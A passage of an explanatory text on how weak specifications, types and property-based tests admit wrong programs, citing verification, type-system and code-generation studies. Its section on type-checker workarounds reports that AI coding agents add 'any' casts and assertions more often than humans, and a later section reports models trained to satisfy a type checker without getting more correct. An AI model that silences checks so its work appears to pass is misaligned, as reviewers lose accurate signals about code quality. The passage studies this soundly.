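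where `beg` and `end` are positions in the list. A caller searches the list [42, 43] for the value 47, with `beg` = 0 and `end` = 1. No whole number lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the assumption is false for this call. Dafny goes on to prove that the entry found is 45, a number that appears neither in the list nor in the search. The call meets the precondition, and by default Dafny gives no warning.

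Dafny also lets programmers write `assume false`, after which every statement is provable. In two of the four code collections that Tomb and Joshi examined, programmers had used it to avoid difficult proofs, and it accounted for 17 warnings. They also found a contradiction among the background facts that Dafny supplied. Dafny's developers have since fixed it.

### Programs that don't return

Hoare's triple expresses partial correctness, which means it constrains a program only if the program finishes. Total correctness also requires the program to finish. *Axiomatic Approach to Total Correctness of Programs* (Manna and Pnueli, 1975) extended Hoare's method to prove partial correctness and termination together. An endless loop is partially correct for every contract, but it is totally correct only if no input meets the precondition.

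The usual way to prove that a loop ends is to find a whole number that gets smaller on every pass and can't fall below zero. In Hoare's division program, the remainder r falls by y on each pass, so the proof needs the precondition y > 0. Dafny requires such a proof for every method, so an endless loop doesn't verify unless the precondition is contradictory.

Hoare pointed out that a program may also fail to finish because it exceeds a limit on memory, time or the size of numbers. He preferred to leave those limits to the machine, which could warn the user when a program exceeded them.

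Exceptions create a similar gap. A Java method that encounters an error can throw an exception instead of returning a value. JML's `ensures` clause applies only when the method returns, so a version of `find_max` that throws an exception for every list longer than ten entries can satisfy the clause. An author can use JML's `signals` clause to specify what must hold after an exception, or can forbid exceptions altogether.

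Sometimes the proof is about a model of the program rather than the program itself. Tolmach and Klaus warn that a language model translating code into Lean may leave out an error path. The resulting proof can be valid and still not cover what the real program does when that error occurs.

### Changing nothing else

A postcondition for a program that changes stored data has to deal with everything the program might change. Here is a contract for a bank transfer:

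```java
//@ ensures from.balance == \old(from.balance) - amount;
//@ ensures to.balance == \old(to.balance) + amount;
void transfer(Account from, Account to, int amount)
```

Both clauses are right, but a method can make the transfer, satisfy both clauses, and still empty every other account in the bank or change the names of the two account holders.

In *"And nothing else"*, Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter trace this trouble to the lack of a general way to say that a procedure changes only what its contract mentions. They connect it with the frame problem, a much older difficulty in artificial intelligence about describing what an action leaves unchanged. Whoever writes the contract must therefore add a clause for everything that stays the same. Suppose the bank has 1,000 accounts, each with a balance, an owner and an overdraft limit. A transfer should change two of these 3,000 values and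 leave the other 2,998 alone. Writing "for every other account" shortens the list, but if someone later adds a postal address to each account, every contract in the program has to be checked again. Borgida and colleagues found such specifications long, cumbersome and hard to change, especially in object-oriented programs, where one class can inherit from another.

Modern specification languages solve much of this by listing what may change instead of what may not. In JML one line is enough:

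```java
//@ assignable from.balance, to.balance;
```

All other existing data must then stay unchanged. Dafny has a similar clause called `modifies`. The list has to be precise, though. If it names the two whole accounts instead of just their balances, the contract again allows the method to rename the account holders.

The transfer contract's precondition also has a gap. If `from` and `to` are the same account and the amount isn't zero, the postcondition requires one balance to be both lower and higher than before. No program can do that, so the contract should either exclude this case or define what should happen.

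### Repeated calls and running time

A condition on one call may not be enough when the calls affect one another. Suppose a clinic gives each patient a ticket with a new number. The postcondition "the result is a positive whole number" accepts a program that hands everyone ticket 1. No condition on the result alone can prevent this, because 1 is a perfectly good number for the first patient. The contract has to mention the earlier tickets. For example, it can keep a set of the numbers already issued and require that

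- the result was not in the set before the call, and
- the set after the call is the old set plus the result.

The set need not exist in the finished program. Many verifiers let authors declare data that exists only for the proof.

Running time is another common omission. A sorting program could try every rearrangement of its input until it finds one that is in order. This program satisfies the full sorting contract and always finishes, so it is totally correct. But a list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 × 10^18 rearrangements, and trying them at a billion per second could take 77 years. The contract can exclude this program by treating the number of steps as part of the output and setting a limit, such as a fixed multiple of n² for a list of length n.

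This works for a limit on each run, but some time requirements apply to all the runs together. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a service whose mean response time over all executions must be less than one second. A single three-second response doesn't show whether the service meets this requirement, because the mean also depends on the other response times.

### Secrets and pairs of runs

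Secrecy has the same difficulty. Suppose a program receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and prints a bit that anyone can read. The printed bit should reveal nothing about the secret. Compare three programs:

| Program | Prints if the secret is 0 | Prints if the secret is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always print 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always print 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Print the secret | 0 | 1 |

"Always print 0" and "always print 1" are both safe programs, so a specification that isn't too strong must accept both. It must then allow either output for either secret. That covers every possible input-output pair, so the specification also accepts the program that prints the secret. No set S of allowed input-output pairs can separate the safe programs from the leaky one.

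A specification that allows more than one output makes this worse. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may print 0, 1 or the secret bit, choosing unpredictably. It can print either 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so it satisfies the policy that the possible outputs don't depend on the secret. A programmer could implement the system so that it always prints the secret. Every output is still one the original system could have produced, but the new system leaks the secret each time. Narrowing the choice of outputs in this way is always safe for ordinary contracts.

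Clarkson and Schneider introduced the name *hyperproperty* for a requirement on the whole set of a system's runs. A useful one for secrecy compares two runs at a time:

if two runs have the same public input, they have the same public output.

The program that prints the secret fails because its two runs have the same public input (none) but different outputs. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys logics that can state such requirements directly, because their formulas contain variables that stand for entire runs. An ordinary verifier can often check such requirements if the programmer combines two copies of the program, gives them the same public input and possibly different secrets, and adds a postcondition that their public outputs are equal.

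Requirements of the form "for every run there is another run such that ..." are harder to check. For systems with finitely many states, Finkbeiner reports that each switch between "for every" and "there is" in a formula adds another exponential to the complexity of checking it.

A specification that compares two runs still checks only what its author counts as public output. A password check that stops at the first wrong character may return the same "no" for every wrong guess, but its running time reveals how many leading characters were right. One well-known definition of secure information flow, which Clarkson and Schneider discuss, deliberately ignores anything an observer could learn from whether the program terminates.

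### Bugs in three verified systems

These omissions have caused trouble in real verified software. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data on several servers and came with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code.

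| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the system to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi's server could crash if a client's request arrived in pieces |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out one request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |

Most of the 11 bugs in the connecting code came from false assumptions about the outside world. Chapar's developers had assumed a reliable network, for instance, but the server used a protocol that can lose packets or deliver them twice. Nine of the 11 bugs could make a server crash or hang. One of the nine was a crash in code generated from a verified function, but the proof did not cover memory use. The function built a list of the entries another server had missed, and it ran out of stack memory if that server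 was more than 500,000 requests behind.

IronFleet's specification allows a server to carry out the same request more than once. A client that gets no reply sends its request again, so the server may receive it twice. If the request is "add 1 to the counter", carrying it out twice gives the wrong total. IronFleet's code discarded duplicates, but the system still verified after Fonseca and colleagues disabled that feature by changing seven lines. They also combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that a single operation could leave the counter at any value.

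IronFleet's developers didn't regard this as a bug. They already knew that the specification didn't cover duplicates, and they said that the application running on top of IronFleet could remove them. In response to the report, they added a comment to the source code saying so. If applications remove duplicates, the specification matches the intended behaviour. Fonseca and colleagues answer that applications generally expect such a library to remove duplicates, and for those users the specification is too weak. Silva and colleagues mention ten further specification bugs that a later tool, IronSpec, found in six verified Dafny systems.

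The other specification bug was in one of Chapar's example clients. The program checked a condition with `if` and then asserted the same condition inside that branch, so the assertion could never fail. The assertion was meant to check that a photo had arrived, but it checked the accompanying post again.

The bug in IronFleet's build tool meant that even programs that asserted `false` could pass. An `assert false` test is therefore also worth running on the verification tools, in the setting where people will use them. Fonseca and colleagues included such tests in a toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

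In more than eight months, the researchers found no bugs in the verified systems' protocols, the rules by which the servers agree. In the bug reports of four widely used unverified systems, they found 12 protocol bugs from a single year. The numbers aren't directly comparable, since the unverified systems are larger and have many more users. Still, protocols are hard to get right, so the absence of protocol bugs is decent evidence that the proofs worked where they applied. Three research prototypes are too few to estimate how often verified systems have bugs elsewhere.

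### An overflow in binary search

A program can be proved to meet its contract and still fail, because the computer doesn't do arithmetic the way the proof assumes. In *Programming Pearls* (1986), Jon Bentley proved a binary search correct and then tested it. Bloch reported in *Extra, Extra* (2006) that the program contained a bug, which had gone unnoticed for two decades. The version Bloch wrote for Java's standard library had the same bug for about nine years, until it broke someone's program.

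The fault is in the line that finds the middle of the current range:

```java
int mid = (low + high) / 2;
```

A Java `int` can't exceed 2,147,483,647, so if `low` is 1,200,000,000 and `high` is 1,300,000,000, their sum wraps around to −1,794,967,296. Half of that is −897,483,648, which isn't a valid array index, so Java throws an exception. In C the consequences are unpredictable. The bug can appear only in arrays of about a billion entries or more, which were inconceivable when Bentley wrote the book but had become common at Google by 2006.

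One correct way to compute the midpoint is `low + (high - low) / 2`, which never produces a number larger than `high`. In 2008 a reader pointed out that Bloch's original fix for C relied on behaviour that the C standard doesn't guarantee.

Hoare dealt with overflow in 1969. On a computer that has only the numbers 0 to 3, computing 3 + 1 might stop the program, give 3 because that is the maximum, or wrap around to 0. Hoare's basic axioms for arithmetic hold in all three cases, so a proof that depends on what happens on overflow has to add an axiom for the particular machine. He also stated that a proof applies to a real program only if the implementation of the programming language conforms to the axioms.

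Dafny's binary search example uses the same midpoint formula, which is correct there because Dafny's `int` type has no upper limit. Java's `int` does, so a proof about Java code has to account for overflow. Java verifiers can check for overflow, but people sometimes relax this check. *Spec-Harness* ran OpenJML with arithmetic failures set to "quiet", so a method that passed could still contain an overflow like Bentley's.

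## Types that wrong programs inhabit

Types are the specifications that programmers write most often. The signature `is_leap : Int → Bool` requires the caller to pass an integer and the function to return true or false. A type checker verifies this for every input without running the program. Logicians call a program of a given type an *inhabitant* of that type. A type is too weak if a wrong program inhabits it, and most types have many wrong inhabitants.

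### Counting inhabitants

For small types, one can count the functions that fit. The counts below cover only *total* functions, which return a result for every input. Two programs count as one function if they always return the same results. `Bool → Bool` has four inhabitants:

| Function | Result for false | Result for true |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | false | true |
| Negation | true | false |
| Always false | false | false |
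| Always true | true | true |

A programmer who wants negation gets little help from the type `Bool → Bool`, because three wrong functions also have it. If the input type has m values and the output type has n, there are n^m functions. A function from two Booleans to one has four possible inputs, so there are 2^4 = 16 such functions, only one of which is "and". For `is_leap`, which takes a 32-bit integer and returns a Boolean, the number of functions has about 1.3 billion digits.

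A generic type, which has to work for every choice of some type X, can be much tighter. Suppose a function takes three items of any type and returns three items of that type:

∀X. (X, X, X) → (X, X, X)

The symbol ∀X means "for every type X". Since the function has no information about X, it can't make a new item or compare the ones it has. Each of its three outputs must be one of the three inputs, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 total functions. Six of them use each item once, and only one reverses the order. If the items were Booleans instead, there would be 8^8 = 16,777,216 functions.

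Some generic types have only one total inhabitant. A function of type ∀X. X → X must return its input, and one that takes a pair (X, Y) and returns an X must return the first item. For these two tasks, the type is a faithful specification.

### What a generic type rules out

The count of 27 assumed that a function can't look inside a value of unknown type. The computer scientist John Reynolds had turned this idea into a theorem, now known as parametricity. Wadler (1989), in *Theorems for free!*, used it to derive a law about a function from its type alone. Take a function r from lists to lists of an arbitrary type:

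r : ∀X. [X] → [X]

The derivation treats a type as a relation between values:

1. Choose any types A and B and any relation between their values. For example, relate each letter to its numeric code.
2. Two lists are related if they have the same length and the entries at each position are related.
3. Two functions are related if they turn related inputs into related outputs.
4. By parametricity, r is related to itself, whatever relation one chose at the start. So if the lists xs and ys are related, r(xs) and r(ys) are related too.

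Now let the relation be a function a that converts each A into a B. The list related to xs is then map(a, xs), which applies a to every entry, and the last step becomes:

map(a, r(xs)) = r(map(a, xs))

If a function r has the generic type [t] → [t], converting each entry in a list before applying r gives the same result as converting the entries afterwards. For example, reversing the letters a, b, c and then looking up their character codes gives [99, 98, 97], and so does looking up the codes first. A function that removes odd numbers breaks this law. Removing the odd numbers from [1, 2, 3] and then adding 1 to each remaining number gives [3], while adding 1 first and then removing the odd numbers gives [2, 4]. That function has the type [Int] → [Int], but it can't have the generic type.

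The law also shows which wrong functions the type still allows. Let A be a type with just the values 0, 1 and 2, and suppose r turns [0, 1, 2] into [2, 1, 0]. For any other list of three entries, let a(0) be its first entry, a(1) its second and a(2) its third. The law then forces r to reverse that list too, so r's result on [0, 1, 2] determines its result on every three-entry list of every type. But the type allows that first result to be any list of 0s, 1s and 2s, such as [], [1, 2] or [0, 0, 0, 0, 0], and r can follow a different pattern for each length. Functions that reverse a list, drop its first entry or return an empty list can therefore all have the same type.

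Sorting fares no better. A generic sorting function takes a comparison and a list:

∀X. (X → X → Bool) → [X] → [X]

Wadler points out that this type also fits a function called `nub`, which takes an equality test and removes adjacent duplicates, so [1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 1] becomes [1, 2, 1]. Laws that follow from the type are true of the intended function but don't identify it. They can still save work. Wadler had earlier helped derive a compiler algorithm using nine general theorems, five of which followed from the types alone.

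Parametricity depends on the programming language. With unrestricted recursion, the law generally holds only for conversions that never return when their input never does. A built-in equality test for all types invalidates the law, because a generic function could then remove duplicates. If a conversion turns both 1 and 2 into 0, removing duplicates from [1, 2] and then converting gives [0, 0], but converting first gives [0]. Vytiniotis and Weirich, in *Free theorems and runtime type representations*, note that inspecting types at run time also invalidates these laws. A Python function with a generic signature can do this, for example by testing whether an entry is an integer.

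### Conditions inside types

More expressive type systems can exclude more programs. A *refinement type* adds a logical condition to an ordinary type, such as "an integer greater than 0". A *dependent type* can mention values, such as the length of a list. The essay *The Specification Spectrum* gives the example of matrix multiplication, whose type can require matching dimensions:

multiply : Matrix(m, k) → Matrix(k, n) → Matrix(m, n)

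Code with mismatched dimensions then doesn't compile, but the type constrains only the dimensions. A function that fills an m-by-n matrix with zeros also inhabits the type, and if all the matrices are square, so does one that multiplies them in the wrong order. The essay's claim that "under-specification is completely neutralized" is therefore true only of the dimensions. The essay later concedes that formal methods shift the burden onto the specification, which can be harder to write than the application.

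A refinement type is a postcondition in another notation, so it leaves the same gaps. For a sorting function, the type "returns an ordered list" admits a program that always returns the empty list. Requiring the output to be as long as the input still admits a program that repeats one entry in place of the others.

A generic element type rules out more wrong programs, because every entry in the output must then come from the input. For [3, 1, 2, 3], this reduces the 35 ordered lists counted earlier to 15, which still include [1, 1, 1, 1].

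A dependent type can also require the result to be a rearrangement of the input, which excludes the remaining wrong programs. The type then contains the full postcondition, and somebody has to prove that the program meets it, which takes more work than checking ordinary types.

### Ways around the type checker

Programmers can turn off much of the checking, often without meaning to. This TypeScript function passes the checker:

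```ts
function readAge(text: string): number {
  return JSON.parse(text);
}
```

`JSON.parse` parses text into a value of type `any`, which the type checker accepts wherever another type is required. If the text is `"forty"`, including the quotation marks, `readAge` returns a string, and adding 1 to it produces `"forty1"`.

A cast such as `value as number` changes the type that the checker uses for a value without changing the value itself. An exclamation mark after an expression makes the checker treat the value as present. Comments such as `# type: ignore` in Python hide errors.

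Programs that never return can have any type. In Haskell, `f x = f x` type-checks as a function from any type to any type. A Python function that only raises an error likewise satisfies every return type. If endless loops count, `Bool → Bool` has nine inhabitants instead of four, because the function can return true, return false or run forever for each input. Endless loops matter more in Lean, where a theorem is a type and a proof is a program of that type. A loop could "prove" any theorem, so Lean requires the recursion in proofs to terminate.

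Checks at run time can catch some of these values, but many inspect only the outer type. Python's `isinstance(x, list)` is true for `[1, "two", None]`. Java's compiler discards the element types of lists, so a cast to "list of strings" succeeds for a list of integers. The program fails later, when it uses an entry as a string.

AI agents bypass type checks more than people do. *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared 545 pull requests (proposed code changes) by agents with 269 by humans, all involving types in TypeScript. Agents added `any` an average of 2.16 times per request, compared with 0.24 for humans. Agents also used more casts and more assertions that a value isn't missing. These are counts per request, so larger requests from agents could explain part of the gap. Results also varied by agent, and GitHub Copilot removed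 more uses of `any` than it added.

Lee and colleagues also found that projects accepted 45.8% of the agents' requests and 25.3% of the humans', and they suggest that type problems may pass review more easily in some contexts. But projects rejected 42.6% of the agents' requests and 2.6% of the humans', which suggests the opposite. Nearly three quarters of the human requests had no decision. Among requests with a decision, projects accepted about 52% of the agents' and 91% of the humans'.

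A low number of type errors can be misleading because `Any` silences errors. *Prompt Less, Infer More* (2026) therefore counts both the checker's alarms and the uses of `Any` when it compares SALT and Aider, two tools that use language models to add types to Python code. The tools produced similar numbers of alarms, but SALT used `Any` less often, so its result is better.

### Bugs that type checkers catch

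*To Type or Not to Type* (Gao, Bird and Barr, 2017) gives the best-known estimate of what type checking catches, based on 400 fixed bugs from 398 JavaScript projects on GitHub. JavaScript has no static types, but TypeScript and a similar system, Flow, add them. For each bug, the researchers restored the code from just before the fix, added type annotations by hand and ran both checkers.

In one example, a function meant to add two numbers receives 3 and the string "0", and JavaScript joins them into "30". Once the parameters have the type `number`, both checkers report the call as an error.

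Each system caught 60 of the 400 bugs, or 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.5% to 18.5%. Together they caught 63. Among the bugs that neither caught, 78% were errors in implementing the specification, such as a wrong condition in a branch. The next largest group was strings with the wrong content, such as a wrong URL, which has the same type as a correct one.

In a small change to its type system, TypeScript 2.0 added a strict option under which a value can be missing only if its type allows it. This option let TypeScript detect 22 bugs that version 1.8 could not, a 58% increase in the number detected.

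The 15% figure probably understates the benefit of types, because the sample included only bugs that had survived whatever testing and review the projects did, and not type errors that a programmer would have fixed within minutes. However, the researchers knew where each bug was when they chose their annotations, which could have inflated the figure.

More recent evidence shows which bugs remain once a project uses types. *From Logic to Toolchains* (Tang, Alimadadi and Sumner, 2026) classified 633 bugs from 16 TypeScript projects. The largest category was build tools and configuration, with 172 bugs. Another 88 involved incorrect calls to libraries or internal interfaces, and 59 were logic errors. Type errors, a category that includes unsafe casts and overly permissive annotations, still accounted for 75. The shares depend on the choice of projects, though, and one small project supplied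 40 of the configuration bugs.

### Model-written code that compiles

Language models make type errors too, and one remedy is to prevent them during generation. A model writes a program one token (a short piece of text) at a time. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) built a checker that tests, after each proposed token, whether any continuation would give a well-typed program. If none would, the model must choose another token.

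Suppose a partial TypeScript program ends in `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` needs a string. The checker rejects a comma here but accepts `.toString()`, which converts the number to a string.

The evaluation covered six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. When the models wrote programs from descriptions, the method removed 74.8% of the compile errors on HumanEval and 56.0% on MBPP. The share of programs that passed the tests rose by an average of only 3.5% relative to the original share. For Gemma 2 27B on HumanEval, it rose from 69.5% to 71.2%.

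The gain is small mainly because most wrong programs compiled to begin with. Some of the programs that compiled only because of the method were also wrong, including 9 of the 26 from Gemma 2 27B. The method helped far more with repairing programs that didn't compile, where correct results rose by 37%. Every program in that task started with the kind of fault that the method prevents.

Even the small gain depends on how one applies the constraint. Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without help and regenerated only the others, so the pass rate couldn't fall. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, applied the same checker throughout, to the same six models. These are two of their HumanEval results at the lowest randomness setting:

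| Model | Compiles, free | Compiles, constrained | Passes tests, free | Passes tests, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 34B | 92.6% | 94.9% | 50.3% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 98.1% | 90.9% | 82.3% | 72.3% |

With CodeLlama, more programs compiled but fewer were correct. The checker is too strict because it supports only part of TypeScript. It rejected 982 of 4,231 programs by Gemma 2 2B that the real compiler accepts. In one task, the model tried to call a function, `isPalindrome`, before defining it. The checker doesn't support this, and the model instead called the built-in `isNaN`, which tests whether a value is not a number. The resulting program type-checked but behaved incorrectly. In other cases, generation ran out of time or tokens. Constraints did improve results for TOML, a simple configuration format, when the checker supported all of it.

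Biagiola and colleagues also trained two models, rewarding them only for satisfying the type checker. On HumanEval, the share of freely generated programs that satisfied it rose from 72% to 92%, but the share of Gemma 2 2B's freely generated programs that passed the tests fell by 3.7 percentage points. The larger model's results barely changed.

These models are small by the standards of late 2026, but stronger ones also write programs that compile but are wrong. In *Perish or Flourish?*, Lang, Lang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, with reasoning turned off, on 721 tasks in four typed languages. The last column is calculated from their figures.

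| Language | Doesn't compile | Compiles but fails a test | Failures among programs that compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 4.6% | 27.5% | 29% |
| Scala | 9.3% | 32.4% | 36% |
| OCaml | 13.7% | 33.4% | 39% |
| Haskell | 24.3% | 32.6% | 43% |

Haskell has the most demanding type system of the four languages, yet compiling was the weakest evidence of correctness there. The model is worse at Haskell, possibly for lack of training data, so this doesn't show that Haskell's types are useless. But a stricter compiler doesn't guarantee that the programs it accepts are better. A low count of failed tests can also mislead. In *PROBE* (2026), Rust had the fewest programs that failed when run, because so many never compiled.

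*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) tests newer models, including GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, on programs for industrial controllers. With a plain prompt, 9.7% of attempts failed to compile and 10.4% ran but behaved wrongly. In *CodeTD* (2026), logic errors account for about 78% of the incorrect programs from modern code models. Thus, in both studies, at least half of the faulty programs compile.

Popular accounts often confuse type errors' share of compile errors with their share of all failures. Mündler and colleagues found that 94% of compile errors came from failed type checks. GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages* (2025) cites that figure and then invites readers to imagine that "94% of your failures went away". *Learning to Guarantee Type Correctness in Code Generation through Type-Guided Program Synthesis* (2025) puts type errors at 33.6% of all failed programs,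 based on earlier studies.

### Where types help most

Types still catch bugs with little effort. In Gao and colleagues' study, catching a bug took an average of 1.7 extra tokens of annotation in Flow and 2.4 in TypeScript, assuming that the rest of the project already had types. Type checking also requires no test inputs, and it covers inputs that no one would have thought to test.

For an AI agent, the compiler also gives feedback before the work is finished. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) counts how many of the agents' changes to one company's codebase were fixes. With Claude Opus, fixes made up 41.7% of the TypeScript changes and 48.4% of the Python changes. With GLM, a weaker model, they made up 63.3% and 86.8%. A plausible reason is that the TypeScript compiler exposed some errors while the agent was still working, so they never needed a separate fix. However,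 the differences between the languages were not individually statistically significant, and the two languages were used for different jobs in the codebase.

Programmers can also choose types that fewer wrong programs inhabit. If customer numbers and order numbers have separate types instead of both being integers, a call that swaps them won't compile. Making a function generic can help even if the program uses it for only one type. A function from lists of integers to lists of integers can insert a 7 that wasn't in its input, but a total function from [X] to [X] that works for every type X can't add new elements.

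A tight type also makes each test prove more. Suppose a total function has the type (X, X, X) → (X, X, X) for every X, in a language where parametricity holds. Only 27 functions are possible. If a test shows that the function turns (0, 1, 2) into (2, 1, 0), it excludes the other 26 and proves that the function reverses every triple of every type. A polymorphic function on lists needs one such test for each length.

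## Properties that wrong programs pass in property-based testing

One test can settle what a function does if its type excludes almost every alternative. Most types exclude far less, so programmers test a function on many inputs. In property-based testing, they write a general statement about the function, called a property, and a tool checks it on generated inputs. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) introduced the method for Haskell. Dozens of languages now have similar tools, including Hypothesis for Python.

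### From a generator to a counterexample

Here is a Hypothesis test for a sorting function:

```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers(), min_size=1))
def test_sort(xs):
    ys = sort(xs)
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(ys, ys[1:]))
```

The first line contains the generator, which produces lists of integers with at least one entry. The last line is the property that the output is in order. A run goes like this:

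1. The generator produces a list.
2. The test sorts the list and evaluates the property.
3. The tool repeats this until the property fails or 100 lists have passed. Programmers can change the number.
4. If the property fails, the tool looks for simpler lists that also fail, and reports the simplest one it finds. This step is called shrinking.

*How to Specify It!* (Hughes, 2020) demonstrates shrinking with the false property that reversing a list leaves it unchanged. QuickCheck found a failing list on the fifth test and reduced it to [0, 1]. It reports this list almost every time, because a counterexample needs two different entries, and 0 and 1 are the simplest pair.

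A property-based testing tool may try every possible input if there are only a few. For example, the Hypothesis documentation describes a test that takes an integer from 0 to 19 and stops after 20 runs.

A unit test states the exact answer for one input, such as [3, 2, 1] for `reverse([1, 2, 3])`. Someone writing a property can't write the answer down, because the inputs haven't been generated yet. The test could compute the answer, but as Hughes points out, that means writing `reverse` a second time, perhaps with the same misconception. Testers therefore look for a condition that is easier to check than the answer, and wrong programs often satisfy it too.

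### Common properties and their wrong programs

In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) gave an AI agent a list of useful patterns for properties, including the ones below. Each one allows a wrong program to pass.

| Pattern | Example | A wrong program that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Round trip | decode(encode(x)) = x | both functions return their input |
| Idempotence | trim(trim(s)) = trim(s) | `trim` always returns an empty text |
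| Invariant | the output of `sort` is in order | `sort` always returns an empty list |
| Related inputs | sin(π − x) = sin(x) | `sin` always returns 0 |
| Agreement with a reference | fast(x) = simple(x) | both versions have the same bug |
| No crash | `parse(text)` returns | `parse` ignores the text |

Most of these are trivial implementations, which do none of the intended work. Few people would write one by accident, but programs with more plausible mistakes can pass the same properties. Suppose an encoder for web addresses should turn "a b" into "a%20b". If it writes the wrong code for a space and the decoder expects the same wrong code, every round trip succeeds. This can easily happen because one person often writes both functions. The fault appears only when another program reads the address.

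A round-trip property rules out any encoder that loses information, since no decoder can restore what was lost. Maaz and colleagues' agent used such a property to find a bug in a package of tools for Amazon's cloud. A function that was supposed to split a dictionary into chunks returned the first chunk repeatedly, so the chunks didn't combine into the original dictionary.

An invariant can also leave out the feature that matters most. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) describes an air traffic control simulator in which an aircraft had to circle a given point. The aircraft flew a loop of the correct shape, but 8.5 nautical miles from the point. A whole suite of properties passed because they checked only the order of the loop's parts, not the aircraft's position.

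The same simulator shows how a test's reference value can share the program's bug. The loops are shaped like racetracks, and their width should be twice the aircraft's turn radius. One property required the width to be within 6% of the expected value, but the test computed that value with the simulator's own turn-radius function. Changing a speed in the simulator from 230 to 200 knots made the loop 24% narrower. The expected width shrank by the same amount, so the test passed.

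Programmers call a copy of a program with a small deliberate change like this a mutant. Canedo tried 46 mutants of the code for these loops. When he based the check on the published flight procedure instead of the simulator's own values, the property tests caught eight more. Conversely, when he made a sound test of another part of the simulator take its expected value from the code, it missed four of 19 mutants that it could have caught. These figures come from one system, whose author also wrote the tests, but in any system, comparing a result with the expected result can't reveal a bug that changes both in the same way.

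### Combining weak properties

Properties that are weak alone can be strong together. Claessen and Hughes give three laws for `reverse`, written here with + for joining lists:

- A: reverse([x]) = [x]
- B: reverse(xs + ys) = reverse(ys) + reverse(xs)
- C: reverse(reverse(xs)) = xs

| Program | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns its input | passes | fails | passes |
| Returns an empty list | fails | passes | fails |
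| Swaps the first and last entries | passes | fails | passes |
| Reverses the list | passes | passes | passes |

Each law accepts at least one of the wrong programs, but A and B together exclude every wrong program. Law B splits a list into single entries, and law A gives the result for each:

reverse([1, 2, 3]) = reverse([3]) + reverse([2]) + reverse([1]) = [3, 2, 1]

The same steps work for any non-empty list. For the empty list, B requires reverse([]) to equal two copies of itself joined together, so reverse([]) must be empty.

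A new property is useful only if it rejects a wrong program that the existing ones accept. Properties A and C together still accept a program that returns its input unchanged. For the web address encoder, one could add the property that encoded text contains no spaces. Alone, this property accepts an encoder that always returns an empty text, but combined with the round-trip property, it rejects both that encoder and the one that returns its input. An encoder that writes every character as a hexadecimal number would still pass both, so a unit test that "a b" becomes "a%20b" is also worth adding.

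Unit tests and property tests tend to catch different bugs. Canedo cites a study by Ravi and Coblenz of 40 Python projects, whose tests caught 1,610 mutants. Unit tests caught 1,365 of them and property tests caught 467, although a single property test was about 50 times as effective as a single unit test. For *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (2025), Tanaka, Tanaka and Shimari had Claude 4 Sonnet write both kinds of test for 16 short programming problems. The property tests were good at finding slow code and unexpected edge cases, while the unit tests were good at checking particular boundary values.

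### Weak properties and narrow generators

A test can miss a bug because the property accepts the wrong output or because the generator doesn't produce an input that triggers the bug. If each generated input has a probability p of making the property fail, n independent tests all pass with probability

(1 − p)^n

| Chance that one input exposes the bug | Missed by 100 tests | Missed by 1,000 tests |
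|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

Running more tests helps as long as each test has some chance of exposing the bug. That chance is zero if the property accepts the wrong output, however good the generator is. It is also zero if the generator can't produce any input that triggers the bug, however strong the property is.

The sorting test above has both faults. Vikram, Sunshine and Lemieux (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?*, use a nearly identical test as an example and point out that it never tries the empty list and never compares the output's entries with the input's. Improving only the generator would catch a sorting function that crashes on the empty list but miss one that throws entries away, and improving only the property would do the reverse.

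Running a test for longer is therefore often the wrong remedy. In Ravi and Coblenz's study, 96% of the mutants that property tests caught needed no more than 350 inputs. Code coverage doesn't identify the fault either, since a test can execute a buggy line and accept its result. *Etna* (2026), a platform for comparing generators, uses planted bugs that each violate the stated property, so if a test misses one, the generator must be responsible.

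### Filters that leave little to test

Generators often produce inputs that a function doesn't have to handle, and a test can discard them. In Hypothesis, the line `assume(n % 2 == 0)` discards odd numbers. Hypothesis replaces the discarded inputs, so it makes about 200 attempts to get 100 even numbers. The final count of 100 doesn't show which inputs were left.

Claessen and Hughes tested the property that inserting a number into an ordered list gives another ordered list. Their first test generated random lists and discarded those that were out of order. Every list with no entries or one entry is in order, but only half of the lists with two entries are, and the share keeps falling as lists get longer. Of the 100 lists that passed in one run, 49 were empty and 32 had a single entry. Only one had five entries and none had more, so the run would have missed a bug that appears only in lists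 of six or more entries.

They recommend a generator that produces ordered lists directly. This fixes the generator, but the property still accepts a function that returns the list unchanged.

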